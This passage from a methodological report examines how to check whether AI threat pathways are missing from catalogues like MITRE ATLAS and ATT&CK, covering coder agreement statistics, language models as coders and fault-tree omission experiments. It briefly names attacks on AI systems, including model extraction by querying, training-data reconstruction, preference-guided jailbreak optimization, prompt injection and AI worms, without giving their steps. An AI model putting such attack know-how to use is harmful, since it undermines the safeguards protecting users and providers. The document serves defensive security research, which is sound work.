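Foundjem and colleagues at Polytechnique Montréal looked for security threats missing from ATLAS. They collected 93 threats and report finding "multiple unreported threats beyond current ATLAS coverage". The sources of the 93 indicate that ATLAS did not lack most of them, though a reader could easily take the quoted claim to mean that it did.

| Source | Number | How the threats entered the study |
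|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 26 | They were all the ATLAS case studies available at the time |
| AI Incident Database | 12 | They matched tactics or techniques in ATLAS or ATT&CK |
| Research papers | 55 | Software based on a language model extracted them |

The first 26 were in ATLAS by definition. The result for the other 67 candidates depends on whether Foundjem and colleagues compared them with the case studies in ATLAS or with its techniques. A missing technique is a much more important gap than a missing case study, because it means that ATLAS has no category for what the attacker did, rather than that MITRE has not written up a particular event.

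Foundjem and colleagues compared the 12 incidents with the case studies in ATLAS. A search of the AI Incident Database for attacks returned 254 results. They found that only 18 of these involved tactics or techniques in ATLAS or ATT&CK, and 12 remained after they removed duplicates. They describe the 12 as attacks that ATLAS doesn't document and use them to complete its case studies. But they selected only incidents that involved tactics or techniques already in ATLAS or ATT&CK, so the 12 are poor evidence that those catalogues lacked techniques.

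Tek Fog, an app for manipulating political discussion in India, is one of the 12. Foundjem and colleagues coded its operators' actions as setting up accounts, using valid accounts to get access, using a pre-trained model, and stealing data. MITRE had no case study of Tek Fog, but they found a technique for each action.

The 236 results that didn't match would have been a better place to look for missing techniques. Many of them probably had nothing to do with attacks on AI, since the search relied partly on keywords such as "attack". But any incident involving a method that neither catalogue contained would have been in this group, and the selection rule would have removed it. Foundjem and colleagues did use 15 "novel" tactics, techniques and procedures from the AI Incident Database, none of them in ATLAS, to test a program that predicts severity. Those 15 are more relevant to the claim than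 the 12 incidents.

The most prominent examples of missing threats seem to come from research papers. One is model extraction, which means stealing a commercial language model by sending it many queries and training a copy on its answers. Another is reconstructing training data that a model has memorised. Yet a table in the same paper assigns ATLAS identifiers to both threats, so if the table is right, ATLAS had entries for them.

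The identifiers are doubtful because they lack the prefix "AML" that MITRE uses for ATLAS techniques. The list of 26 case studies provides better evidence for model stealing, since it includes an attack on Google Translate and two other translation services in which researchers copied commercial models by querying them. Stealing a language model in this way is a special case of an attack already recorded in ATLAS, so "narrower" would be a fairer code than "uncovered".

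A third example, preference-guided optimization, is a stronger candidate for a missing threat. An attacker repeatedly asks a model to compare versions of an input and uses its judgments to improve the attack. This can produce a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Foundjem and colleagues assign an ATLAS identifier to jailbreaks in general. Whether the new method is missing therefore depends on how specific the catalogue's entries need to be, because ATLAS may have covered jailbreaks but not this way of finding them.

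The study also examined 834 flaws in machine learning software, all documented in CVE, a public list of software flaws. They are absent from ATLAS because MITRE lists methods of attack there, not individual bugs.

Finally, the study's copy of ATLAS was out of date by the time the study appeared in December 2025. Version 5.1.0, released the month before, had 32 more techniques, which a fair test of "current" coverage would have included. Foundjem and colleagues have good evidence that ATLAS lacked case studies of some known attacks, but much weaker evidence that it lacked techniques. To find out whether it did, a coder would have to compare the 55 threats from research papers with the techniques in a specified version of ATLAS.

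### One list, several lists or a literature search

Using one list makes the most sense when the team's question is about that list. Someone who wants to propose a new technique to MITRE needs to know whether ATLAS already contains it, and a match in the MIT repository is irrelevant. But a pathway may be missing from a list only because it falls outside that list's scope, so a team that wants to call a pathway new needs to check other sources too.

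Combining lists can fill gaps in scope. ATLAS and the MIT repository go well together because ATLAS has detailed entries on attacks and the repository includes harm without an attacker. Adding more lists of the same kind helps less, because the frameworks in the MIT review tend to include the same popular subdomains. If each framework included eight subdomains at random, ten frameworks together would miss fewer than 2 per cent of the subdomains on average. But a team that picked ten of the 74 documents at random would have a 47 per cent chance of getting none of the five with entries on multi-agent risks, and a 75 per cent chance of getting neither of the two that mention the welfare of AI systems.

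Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a combined list in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They drew up 55 threats using ATLAS, three OWASP lists and other sources, then compared them with 26 insurance products and exclusions to find out which AI-related losses insurers publicly offer to cover.

Many of the 55 threats overlap. Prompt injection and indirect prompt injection have separate entries, although Leung and colleagues say the two almost always occur together for insurance purposes. AI worms also have their own entry, although they are largely a way for indirect prompt injection to spread. Leung and colleagues kept the overlaps so that readers could trace each threat to its original catalogue, and because attacks that look alike to a security expert can fall under different insurance policies. They acknowledge that the total partly reflects how finely they divided the subject.

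Overlapping entries do little harm to a novelty check, since a pathway is covered whether it matches one entry or three. But they distort totals. A team that reported matching "30 of 55 known threats" might have counted prompt injection several times.

Differences in how finely the lists divide threats cause more trouble. If a match in any list is enough, the coarsest list determines nearly every verdict. A team could code forty pathways against ATLAS and find fifteen uncovered, then add the MIT subdomains and find none uncovered. Reporting only the second result would hide the fifteen gaps in ATLAS. It is better to give each list its own column and report the combined verdict and the type of match alongside. Each list also needs its own version and date, because some lists are still changing. Ten of the threats in Leung and colleagues' catalogue come from the OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10,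 which was still an incubator project in May 2026, and they call this the most volatile part of their catalogue.

Even a good combination of lists can omit threats that people in another profession discuss openly. Leung and colleagues are especially concerned about foundation model concentration, in which many companies depend on the same AI model and one failure causes losses at all of them. They cite an executive at the insurance broker Aon who warned about such losses in the *Financial Times*. A team that checked only lists of attack techniques might find no match and announce the threat as new, although insurers were already worrying about it.

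The main argument for adding a literature search is that papers on a single threat usually appear before anyone catalogues it. A search can also reach fields that the catalogues' publishers don't follow closely.

The objection is that a search has no natural end, and finding nothing may only mean that the team used the wrong words. Slattery and colleagues had a related problem when they used software that ranks records by likely relevance, so that people can stop reading when the useful ones run out. They knew of four key papers that ought to appear. Three did, but a bug had left the fourth several thousand records further down the list. When they switched to a different model, the fourth paper appeared within the first two records. A team can likewise choose a few papers it already knows and check that its search finds them.

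A novelty check also needs a separate search for each pathway, using the actor, method and harm as search terms, along with older names for each. Foundjem and colleagues instead took a random sample of 300 from the 4,820 articles they found on machine learning security. This is a reasonable way to learn which attacks researchers discuss most, but each article had only about a 6 per cent chance of selection. If just one paper had already described a team's pathway, the sample would probably have missed it.

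Searching the literature for all forty pathways would be too much work, so the team can start with the catalogues. It can code every pathway against ATLAS and the MIT entries, set aside those that are equal to an existing entry, and search the literature for the rest, including "narrower" matches whose distinctive feature has no entry. If the search finds nothing, the team can report that it did not find the pathway in the named versions of the catalogues or in the named databases on a given date, and list the search terms it used. This is a more modest claim than "new", but other people can check it.

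## Whether coders agree, and what their errors do to the count

Two people can check the same pathways against the same version of a list and report different numbers of uncovered ones, because one may read a definition more loosely or overlook an entry. A team can measure how often coders disagree by having a second person code the same pathways. But when few pathways are uncovered, the most obvious measure, the share of pathways on which the coders agree, makes the coding look much more reliable than it is.

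### Cohen's kappa

The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of pathways to which both coders gave the same verdict. In an invented example, two coders check the same 200 pathways and mark each one "covered" or "uncovered".

| | Second coder: uncovered | Second coder: covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: uncovered | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| First coder: covered | 9 | 176 | 185 |
| Total | 15 | 185 | 200 |

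The coders agreed on 182 of the 200 pathways, or 91 per cent, but they both marked nearly all of those covered. At least one coder marked 24 pathways uncovered, and both did so for only 6. Someone who marked every pathway covered without reading it would agree with the first coder on 185 pathways, or 92.5 per cent, and would therefore look more reliable than the second coder.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the coders would reach by chance:

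kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each gave out the same number of uncovered verdicts at random. Each marked 7.5 per cent of the pathways uncovered, so both would mark a given pathway uncovered with probability 0.075 × 0.075, or about 0.006, and covered with probability 0.925 × 0.925, or about 0.856. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.861. Kappa is therefore (0.910 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861), or about 0.35. A kappa of 0, which the coder who didn't read anything would get, means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

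Researchers often describe kappa values with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On their scale, 0.35 is "fair" and anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These labels are only conventions, and a "substantial" kappa may still be too low for some purposes.

Kappa also depends on how rare the uncovered pathways are. Suppose two coders each recognise 80 per cent of the uncovered pathways and 90 per cent of the covered ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half of the pathways are really uncovered, their kappa will be about 0.5. If only 5 per cent are, it will be about 0.2, even though the coders are just as accurate. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove the coders were careless. Estimates of kappa are also imprecise when one verdict is rare. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the kappa of 0.35 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.6. For these reasons, a team should publish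 the full table of verdicts along with the kappa.

A team that uses all three verdicts can calculate a weighted kappa, which gives more weight to larger disagreements. With the common quadratic weights, a disagreement between "covered" and "uncovered" counts four times as much as one between "covered" and "partly covered".

### Agreement in coding incident reports

Researchers have measured agreement on a related task, matching reports of real attacks to ATT&CK, usually to build test sets for software. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean kappa of 0.68 over 114 techniques, of which 65 (57 per cent) reached 0.7. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (Das, Banik and colleagues, 2026) gives a weighted kappa of 0.67, and *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues,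 2026) gives a kappa of 0.76. *CTI-HAL* (Della Penna, Natella and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

All four results are "substantial" on the usual scale, but they come from different tasks.

| Source | Material that two people coded | Task | Stage of measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Samples of about 10% of the sentences, from 83 reports | Choose techniques for each sentence | After relabelling | Mean kappa 0.68 |
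| Das and colleagues | 147 existing matches, from 25 reports | Judge whether each match is right | Before discussion | Weighted kappa 0.67 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Every sentence in 150 reports | Choose techniques for each sentence | Before adjudication | Average kappa 0.76 |
| Della Penna and colleagues | 12 reports on one attacker group | Mark relevant passages and choose a technique for each | On passages that both coders had marked | Average alpha 0.70 |

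The coders in the study by Das and colleagues marked techniques that someone else had chosen as supported, partly supported or unsupported. This is probably easier to agree on than choosing a technique, because two people can both accept a reasonable match that neither would have picked.

Measured agreement also depends on when researchers measure it. Ryan and colleagues had their coders reconsider 981 sentences for which early agreement was low, and calculated the final kappa after that review. Cheng and colleagues measured agreement before anyone resolved the disagreements, but they had prepared their three coders thoroughly. Each had to label at least 80 per cent of 30 test sentences correctly, read a 20-page guide and code five practice reports. Coders who did badly on the practice reports received feedback before they continued. Two people using ATT&CK for the first time would probably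 agree less.

The averages differ too. The mean over 114 techniques gives rare techniques the same weight as common ones, and a single disagreement can sharply lower a rare technique's kappa. Ryan and colleagues found 27 techniques only once in 2,076 sentences. Most of these were probably not in the samples that both coders labelled, and the paper doesn't explain how the mean includes them.

The figure from Della Penna and colleagues leaves out disagreement about which passages describe a technique. In one report, one coder marked 22 passages and the other marked 19. Depending on how the researchers matched the passages, the coders marked between 9 and 12 in common and chose the same technique for between 6 and 9 of those. Alpha for this report averaged 0.65, but only because it ignored passages that just one coder had marked. If those count as disagreements, the coders agreed on between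 19 and 31 per cent of the passages that either of them marked. Coders could disagree about a pathway in the same way, since a coder who doesn't notice an unusual feature can't report that the catalogue lacks it.

Das and colleagues published their full table of verdicts, which shows how well the two coders agreed on the rarest verdict, "unsupported". The coders gave the same verdict on 132 of the 147 matches, or 90 per cent. At least one of them called 15 matches unsupported, but both did so for only 6. This is better than the 6 out of 24 in the invented example, but they still disagreed about most of the matches that either rejected. After discussing the results, the team removed 9 of the 147 matches and changed 25, so almost a quarter of the original coding needed some correction. Nobody has checked the dataset's other 125 reports in the same way.

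All four studies concern attacks that had already happened. An incident report can name the attacker's tools and quote the commands, and Cheng and colleagues accepted only reports with enough technical detail to code. An imagined pathway may be no more specific than an AI agent that "gains access" to a bank. One coder might choose the most likely technique while another declines to choose any. Agreement is probably lower on imagined pathways unless the team asks each pathway's author what they meant, which is rarely possible with a published report.

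These reports also give coders little practice in finding gaps. Das and colleagues took their reports mainly from the documents that MITRE cites as evidence for ATT&CK's entries, so a coder will seldom meet an attack that ATT&CK lacks. The kappas therefore show that trained people can agree fairly well about which known technique an incident involves, but they give little information about whether those people would agree that a catalogue does not cover a pathway.

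### Different labels for the same threat

When security companies label threats separately, they agree much less. Virkud and colleagues compared how the detection rules of Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic labelled 37 threats, including malware, software flaws and attacker groups. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared a technique. The products agreed completely on only one threat, and on 37 of the 296 technique labels overall. For the attacker group FIN7, the three products used 14 different techniques between them and had none in common.

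Some of this disagreement is reasonable. One company may have written a rule for an attacker group's phishing emails while another wrote one for the group's malware. Virkud and colleagues acknowledge this. They also compared finished labels instead of giving several coders the same text, so their figures don't measure agreement between people doing the same task, as a kappa would.

The individual cases they describe are better evidence, because the products were meant to detect the same behaviour. One case involves a flaw in pkexec, a Linux utility, that lets an attacker gain more control of a machine. Carbon Black labelled it Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism, while Splunk and Elastic used Exploitation for Privilege Escalation. Virkud and colleagues think both labels are valid, and say MITRE's descriptions of the two techniques are hard to tell apart.

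In another case, Splunk and Elastic had almost identical rules for suspicious uses of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Splunk labelled the behaviour as a way of stealing data, and Elastic labelled it as a way of communicating with a machine the attacker controls. An analyst could therefore reach a different conclusion about the attacker's goal depending on which product their employer had bought. Even one company's labels can be inconsistent. Carbon Black had two rules for the NotPetya malware. Anything that triggered the narrower rule would also trigger the broader one, but only the broader rule was labelled OS Credential Dumping.

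Virkud and colleagues conclude that the companies apply labels in "equally-valid but inconsistent ways". A MITRE employee told them that this variety might not be a problem and might even be good. The researchers agree that inconsistent labels are unlikely to mislead experienced analysts who use ATT&CK to explain an attack, but they object to using the same labels to measure how secure a company is.

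In a novelty check, disagreement about codes doesn't always change the number of uncovered pathways. In each of these cases, both companies found a technique, so a team would mark the behaviour covered whichever label it chose. But disagreement does make duplicates harder to find, because two write-ups of the same attack may get different codes. The team should calculate agreement separately for codes and for verdicts, since high agreement on one doesn't guarantee high agreement on the other.

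### The untested MIT subdomains

Slattery and colleagues report no comparable figure for the MIT repository in their March 2026 paper, and they had run no formal test with outside coders. Agreement could be better than for ATT&CK because coders choose from only 24 subdomains, or worse because many risks fit several subdomains and the coder has to pick one.

Outsiders could test this fairly easily because the database is public. Two people could each code the same 100 entries without seeing MIT's codes. If they agreed on 70 entries and would have agreed on 6 per cent by chance, kappa would be about 0.68, with a margin of error of about 0.1. At five minutes an entry, each person would need a little over eight hours. A team that plans to sort its own pathways into the subdomains would learn more by testing a sample of those pathways, since a detailed pathway may be harder to place than an entry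 like "Privacy risks".

### Language models as coders

A team with hundreds of pathways may want a language model to do some of the coding. Researchers usually score a model's coding with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's codes that are right) and recall (the share of the right codes that the model finds). An F1 of 100 per cent means that the model assigned no wrong codes and missed no right ones.

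The published scores range from very poor to good. Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models on single sentences, with 211 techniques to choose from, and the best scored 22 per cent. A model that also received the five most relevant ATT&CK definitions for each sentence scored 32 per cent. Cheng and colleagues reached 87 per cent with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their task was easier because they scored whole reports and counted a technique as found if the model identified it anywhere in the report.

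They also split the work into stages. The model lists the attacker's acts, a program finds the sentences that describe each one, and the model proposes five techniques for each act. The model then compares each proposal with those sentences and MITRE's definition of the technique. GPT-4o scored only 58 per cent when it did everything in response to one prompt, even with an instruction to reason step by step. Splitting the work improved the scores of five of the six models tested. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 68 to 62 per cent because it accepted too many wrong techniques.

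Models seem to score higher on shorter texts. Della Penna and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, scored 61 per cent on a set that included reports of up to 2,000 words and 77 per cent on reports of 400 to 800 words. Most pathway write-ups are probably short enough to benefit. Many of the models in these studies were small or already old when the studies appeared, so a team should test the model it intends to use rather than rely on the published scores.

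Models often assign a technique because its name resembles a word in the text. In one example from Ryan and colleagues, attackers "staged" ransomware on each machine, and a model assigned Data Staged, which is about gathering data before stealing it. The correct technique was Ingress Tool Transfer, which covers bringing tools into a network.

Automated methods also confuse similar techniques. Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Reports*, tested 29 of them on 90 reports about three well-known attacks. The best F1 was 79 per cent for the SolarWinds attack and 55 per cent for the one on XZ Utils, a widely used software package. A third of the best method's wrong answers for SolarWinds had descriptions very close to that of a correct technique. For example, the method confused Develop Capabilities with Obtain Capabilities.

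Using several programs doesn't necessarily solve this, because they can make the same mistake. Haque and colleagues found that all eight methods based on a large language model wrongly reported Exploit Public-Facing Application in at least one of the attacks. All eight used the same model, with different prompts and training. A team that ran one model twice might get an excellent kappa for coding that was consistently wrong.

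Whether a model finds too many matches or too few also matters for a novelty check. In the tests by Ryan and colleagues, about nine in ten of the techniques that Gemma 3 12B reported were wrong. A coder with that error rate would make nearly every pathway look covered. GPT-OSS 20B found at most 4 per cent of the techniques that were there, which would make nearly every pathway look new.

For someone looking for new threats, the most important answer a coder can give is "no category fits", and none of these studies tests it directly. Ryan and colleagues come closest, because they included 795 sentences that describe no technique. One such sentence said that the attackers had probably wanted to avoid detection, and a model labelled it Hijack Execution Flow, apparently because it contained the words "evade" and "execution". But they report no separate score for these sentences, and a model that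 correctly recognised every sentence without a technique could still assign every attack that ATT&CK lacks to an existing category.

Cheng and colleagues' method allows a similar answer, but only at the last stage. The model has to propose five techniques for every act, even if none fits, and can then reject all five. In one report, attackers used fake network addresses and the model proposed Proxy. It then rejected the match because nothing in the report showed the attackers sending traffic through an intermediary. The program keeps a match only if the model scores it at least 0.7 out of 1. A stricter threshold would leave more acts without a technique, so the number of uncovered pathways would depend partly on this setting. Even at 0.7, the model rejected 24 correct matches.

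A team can test whether coders recognize that no category fits by removing a technique from the list. It might delete Phishing, give the coder several descriptions of phishing emails, and count how often the coder answers "no category fits" instead of choosing something like User Execution. The test works for both people and models. It may be too easy, though, because a coder who knows ATT&CK well could notice that Phishing is missing, while a really new threat never had a category to remember.

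Language models may be more useful for checking matches than for making them. Das and colleagues asked four models to judge the same 147 matches that their human coders had judged. The best, Qwen3.6 27B, had a weighted kappa of 0.80 against the verdicts the humans settled on after discussion. The models then judged the corrected matches, none of which the humans considered unsupported, and wrongly rejected between 3 and 7 per cent of them.

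### How errors change the number of uncovered pathways

An error rate of a few per cent can greatly distort a small count. Suppose that 10 of 200 pathways, or 5 per cent, are truly uncovered, meaning that a coder who knew every entry and applied the rules perfectly would mark them as uncovered. Suppose also that a real coder recognises 80 per cent of the uncovered pathways (the coder's sensitivity) and 90 per cent of the covered ones (the coder's specificity).

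| | Truly uncovered | Truly covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder marks uncovered | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Coder marks covered | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The coder reports 27 uncovered pathways, almost three times the true number, and is right about only 8 of them. Covered pathways outnumber uncovered ones 19 to 1, so miscoding even 10 per cent of the covered ones produces more false discoveries than there are uncovered pathways. A team with forty write-ups and the same error rates would label about five as uncovered and be right about fewer than two of those.

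Coders are likely to make different errors with different lists. The Enterprise part of ATT&CK has about 700 techniques and sub-techniques, so a coder can easily overlook the right one and mark a covered pathway as uncovered. A coder is unlikely to overlook one of the 24 MIT subdomains, but they are so broad that it is easy to force a pathway into one that doesn't fit, which may mean marking an uncovered pathway as covered.

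If the team knows its coder's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true share of uncovered pathways. The reported share is made up of uncovered pathways that the coder recognises and covered ones that the coder gets wrong:

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

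true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the reported share is 27 out of 200, or 0.135. The true share is therefore (0.135 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), which is 0.035 / 0.7, or 5 per cent.

The correction works perfectly here because the example gives the exact error rates. A real team has to estimate them, and small errors in the estimated specificity make a large difference to the corrected count. The table varies the specificity while keeping the 27 uncovered verdicts and the sensitivity of 0.8 fixed.

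| Assumed specificity | Estimated true share | Uncovered pathways, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Below zero | None |
| 0.88 | 2.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 5.0% | 10 |
| 0.92 | 7.6% | 15 |
| 0.95 | 11.3% | 23 |

The first row gives an impossible answer because a specificity of 0.85 would produce more false discoveries than the total number of discoveries the coder reported. Suppose the team tests its coder on 100 pathways known to be covered, and the coder wrongly classifies 10 as uncovered. The best estimate of the specificity is 0.90, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.95. Even if the team knows the sensitivity exactly, the true number of uncovered pathways could be anywhere from 0 to 23.

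Sensitivity matters less when uncovered pathways are rare. With a specificity of 0.90, lowering the sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the estimate from 10 pathways to 14. The team can estimate sensitivity with the test that removes techniques from the list, but the result will probably be too high if removed techniques are easier to notice than new threats.

The correction also applies only to the total. A team can use it to estimate that about 10 of its 200 pathways are uncovered, but not to identify which of the 27 candidates those are. It is most useful for a large set that nobody has time to check, such as several thousand pathways coded by a language model. A team with only 27 candidates should check each of them.

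### Coding rules that reduce the errors

Two people should code every pathway separately, and a third should review each one that either of them marks uncovered. If the two coders in the example made independent mistakes, at least one of them would mark about 46 of the 200 pathways uncovered, including nearly all of the 10 that truly are. Accepting only the pathways that both marked would shorten the list to about eight, six of them right, but would miss almost four of the 10. Real coders tend to find the same pathways difficult, so a second coder will help somewhat less than this calculation suggests.

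The third person's main job is to look for an entry that the coders overlooked. Cheng and colleagues required their adjudicators to cite the relevant part of MITRE's description for every decision. Under a similar rule, an adjudicator who changes a verdict to "covered" would have to identify the words in the entry's definition that include the pathway's distinctive feature. If there are no such words, the match is probably forced.

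The coders' free-text notes on what the nearest entry leaves out also help explain their disagreements. Cheng and colleagues found that coders often differed over sentences that described two acts, techniques that a report implied but didn't state, and passages that gave the attacker's goal but not the method. The notes show which of these problems caused a disagreement. If a pathway doesn't specify a method, for example, the author should add one before anyone codes it again.

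A coder's persuasive note could sway the adjudicator. Cheng and colleagues showed their adjudicators both coders' labels but not their reasons. A team could do the same for a provisional decision, then have the adjudicator read the notes and record any change.

The team should also review a sample of the pathways marked covered, because otherwise it won't notice forced fits. In the single-coder example, 2 of the 173 covered verdicts are wrong. A random sample of 50 has only about an even chance of including at least one of them, so the team should add pathways that are more likely to be wrong, such as "narrower" matches and those the two coders matched to different entries.

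The random part of the sample still lets the team estimate how many uncovered pathways it has missed. If the adjudicator confirms 8 of the 27 uncovered verdicts and finds one more uncovered pathway in the random 50, about 3 or 4 of the 173 are probably uncovered, for a total of 11 or 12. This estimate is rough, but the team can make it without knowing the coder's sensitivity or specificity.

Coders can become less careful during a long project. Cheng and colleagues had coders recode 5 per cent of their sentences midway through, and hid 15 sentences with known answers among the rest. If a coder got more than 15 per cent of the hidden sentences wrong, the team reviewed that coder's work again. In a novelty check, some of the hidden items should fit no existing category, because otherwise the test only measures how well coders recognise threats already on the list.

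## Whether a list of categories makes people overlook what is missing from it

A coder can mark a pathway as uncovered only after noticing that something in it has no category. Anthropic's researchers did so when they coded against ATT&CK and noticed that it had no entry for AI orchestration. But working from a list might make such gaps harder to notice. Whether it does is a question about people's attention, separate from what a catalogue can record, and experiments can help to answer it. The best-known experiments are about a car that won't start.

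### The fault-tree experiments

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Engineers use fault trees to assess risks they have little direct experience of, such as accidents at nuclear power stations. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when some branches are missing.

In the experiment, as described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), one group of college students saw a tree with six kinds of problem that can stop a car from starting: the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was called "All Other Problems". Two more groups each saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged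 to each branch. The instructions for all three groups included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Leaving branches off the diagram doesn't make car failures less common, so students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have counted those failures under "other". The table compares what they should have done with what they did. The last column is approximate because Slovic and colleagues report only that "other" about doubled.

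| Branch | Full tree | Shortened tree, correct answer | Shortened tree, actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting, ignition and mischief | 39% | Not shown | Not shown |
| Battery, fuel and other engine problems | 53% | 53% | About 84% |
| All other problems | 8% | 47% | About 16% |

Even the doubling is weak evidence that the students noticed the three missing branches. If they had forgotten those branches completely and scaled up the rest to reach 100 per cent, "other" would still have risen from 8 to about 13 per cent, only slightly less than it did.

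A second study gave the same result. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause, so the omission affected their view of the total danger as well as its causes.

Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as "almost as insensitive" to the missing branches as the students. That may be a little harsh, because later accounts put the mechanics' increase in "other" at about half of what it should have been, and the students' at only about a fifth. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laymen, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they still didn't adjust fully. An experienced coder is therefore probably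 less likely than a new one to overlook a gap, but can still do so.

### Why people underestimate "other"

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- Availability. People judge a cause by how easily examples come to mind, and a branch labelled "ignition system" brings faulty ignitions to mind. Without the branch, people may not think of them.
- Ambiguity. People may think of the missing cause but put it in a branch that is still there. Someone who sees no ignition branch could reasonably count a worn spark plug under "other engine problems".
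- Credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included every important cause, so whatever is left must be rare. This would be a sensible inference from a misleading diagram, and not a failure of attention.

To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the fault tree was. They also had people list causes themselves to test availability, and sort causes into branches to test ambiguity. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity made the problem worse whenever a tree's designers couldn't remove it from the causes or categories. Credibility explained none of the effect, even though people had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like.

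Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general explanation in 1994, called support theory. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of "support", which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is the support for A as a share of the total:

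P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A is a general description that includes two cases, A1 and A2, the theory predicts that

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

People judge an event to be more likely when its specific cases are named, and judging each case separately can raise the total further. For example, they think that a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more likely than a death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. "All other problems" is an extreme case of a general description because it names no specific problem.

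The theory also gives a way to measure how little the students noticed of what was missing. If the branches they could see kept the same support as in the full tree, 53 units, then "other" must have had a support of about 10 to receive 16 per cent. Its support had been 8 in the full tree and should have risen to 47.

People might treat a named case as a hint from the researcher that it is common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler told people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit gave no hint about family size, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent. This agrees with Russo and Kolzow's result on credibility.

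### How far the results apply to coding

The fault-tree experiments measured estimates of probability, whereas a coder assigns a written pathway to a category. The students had to recall ignition problems unprompted, but a coder works from a write-up that includes details such as an AI agent attacking thirty companies in a weekend. Forgetting should therefore be a smaller problem in coding than in the experiments, so the 1978 figures do not show that coders miss four fifths of what a catalogue lacks.

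Ambiguity is likely to carry over to threat catalogues more directly, because counting a worn spark plug under "other engine problems" is much like forcing a new threat into an existing category. Comparing definitions instead of titles should reduce this problem, since a catalogue's definitions give a coder much more to go on than the students had. But definitions can be vague too, and a tired coder may stop reading once a title looks right.

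A catalogue's credibility could matter more in coding than it did for cars. A coder who knows that MITRE has maintained ATT&CK for years may assume that any real technique must be in it, and keep looking until something seems to match. Russo and Kolzow's result is some evidence against this, but they didn't study people working with a famous catalogue.

Availability is probably most harmful before coding starts, when the team is still thinking of pathways. Like the students, its members must then come up with possibilities that nobody has written down. If they have just read a catalogue, its entries will come to mind first. If their write-ups then included no unusual pathways, that would look like evidence that the catalogue was complete.

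In *Three Approaches to Qualitative Content Analysis* (2005), Hsiu-Fang Hsieh and Sarah Shannon describe a related bias in directed content analysis, the method that Ogbanufe and Agrawal used. They warn that researchers who start from a theory when they code interviews or documents are more likely to find evidence for it than against it, and that focusing too much on the theory can blind them to the context. One of their remedies is to highlight every relevant passage before applying any codes, so that the list of codes doesn't determine which passages the coder considers. This is advice from experienced researchers rather than an experimental result, and they don't estimate how often coders miss something.

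### What an "other" category can do

Adding an "other" option to the coding form may not be enough. The students had one, along with a warning that the list was incomplete, and they still put too little in it. Coders may do better because the text in front of them contains the material that doesn't fit, but the option helps only if they notice that no other category fits.

An "other" category can also lose information when people use it. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classifications such as the International Classification of Diseases, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star draw attention to residual categories such as "other" and "not elsewhere classified", which let people file a case that has no category of its own. Anyone who later reads only the codes can't tell what the case was. Ten unusual pathways filed under "other" might describe ten different threats or the same new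 threat ten times.

Disease coders partly solve this problem by separating conditions that the record names but the classification doesn't list from conditions that the record describes too vaguely to classify. A team checking pathways could offer two similar options, "no category fits" and "not enough detail", and require anyone who chooses either one to write a sentence about what is missing. The first option would identify possible gaps in the catalogue, and the second would identify write-ups that need more work.

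### Evidence that lists help people notice things

The results for the full fault tree also support using lists. Students who saw branches for ignition and mischief gave those causes much more weight than students who had to think of them on their own, so naming the causes kept students from overlooking them. People who favour a fixed catalogue can argue that the solution to omissions is a longer list.

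Studies of security work give this argument some support. In *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls*, De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015) asked air traffic management professionals to assess a system's security. They report that participants without security expertise who used a catalogue identified threats of the same quality as security experts who worked without one. The experts valued a catalogue mainly for its shared terms and as a check that they had forgotten nothing.

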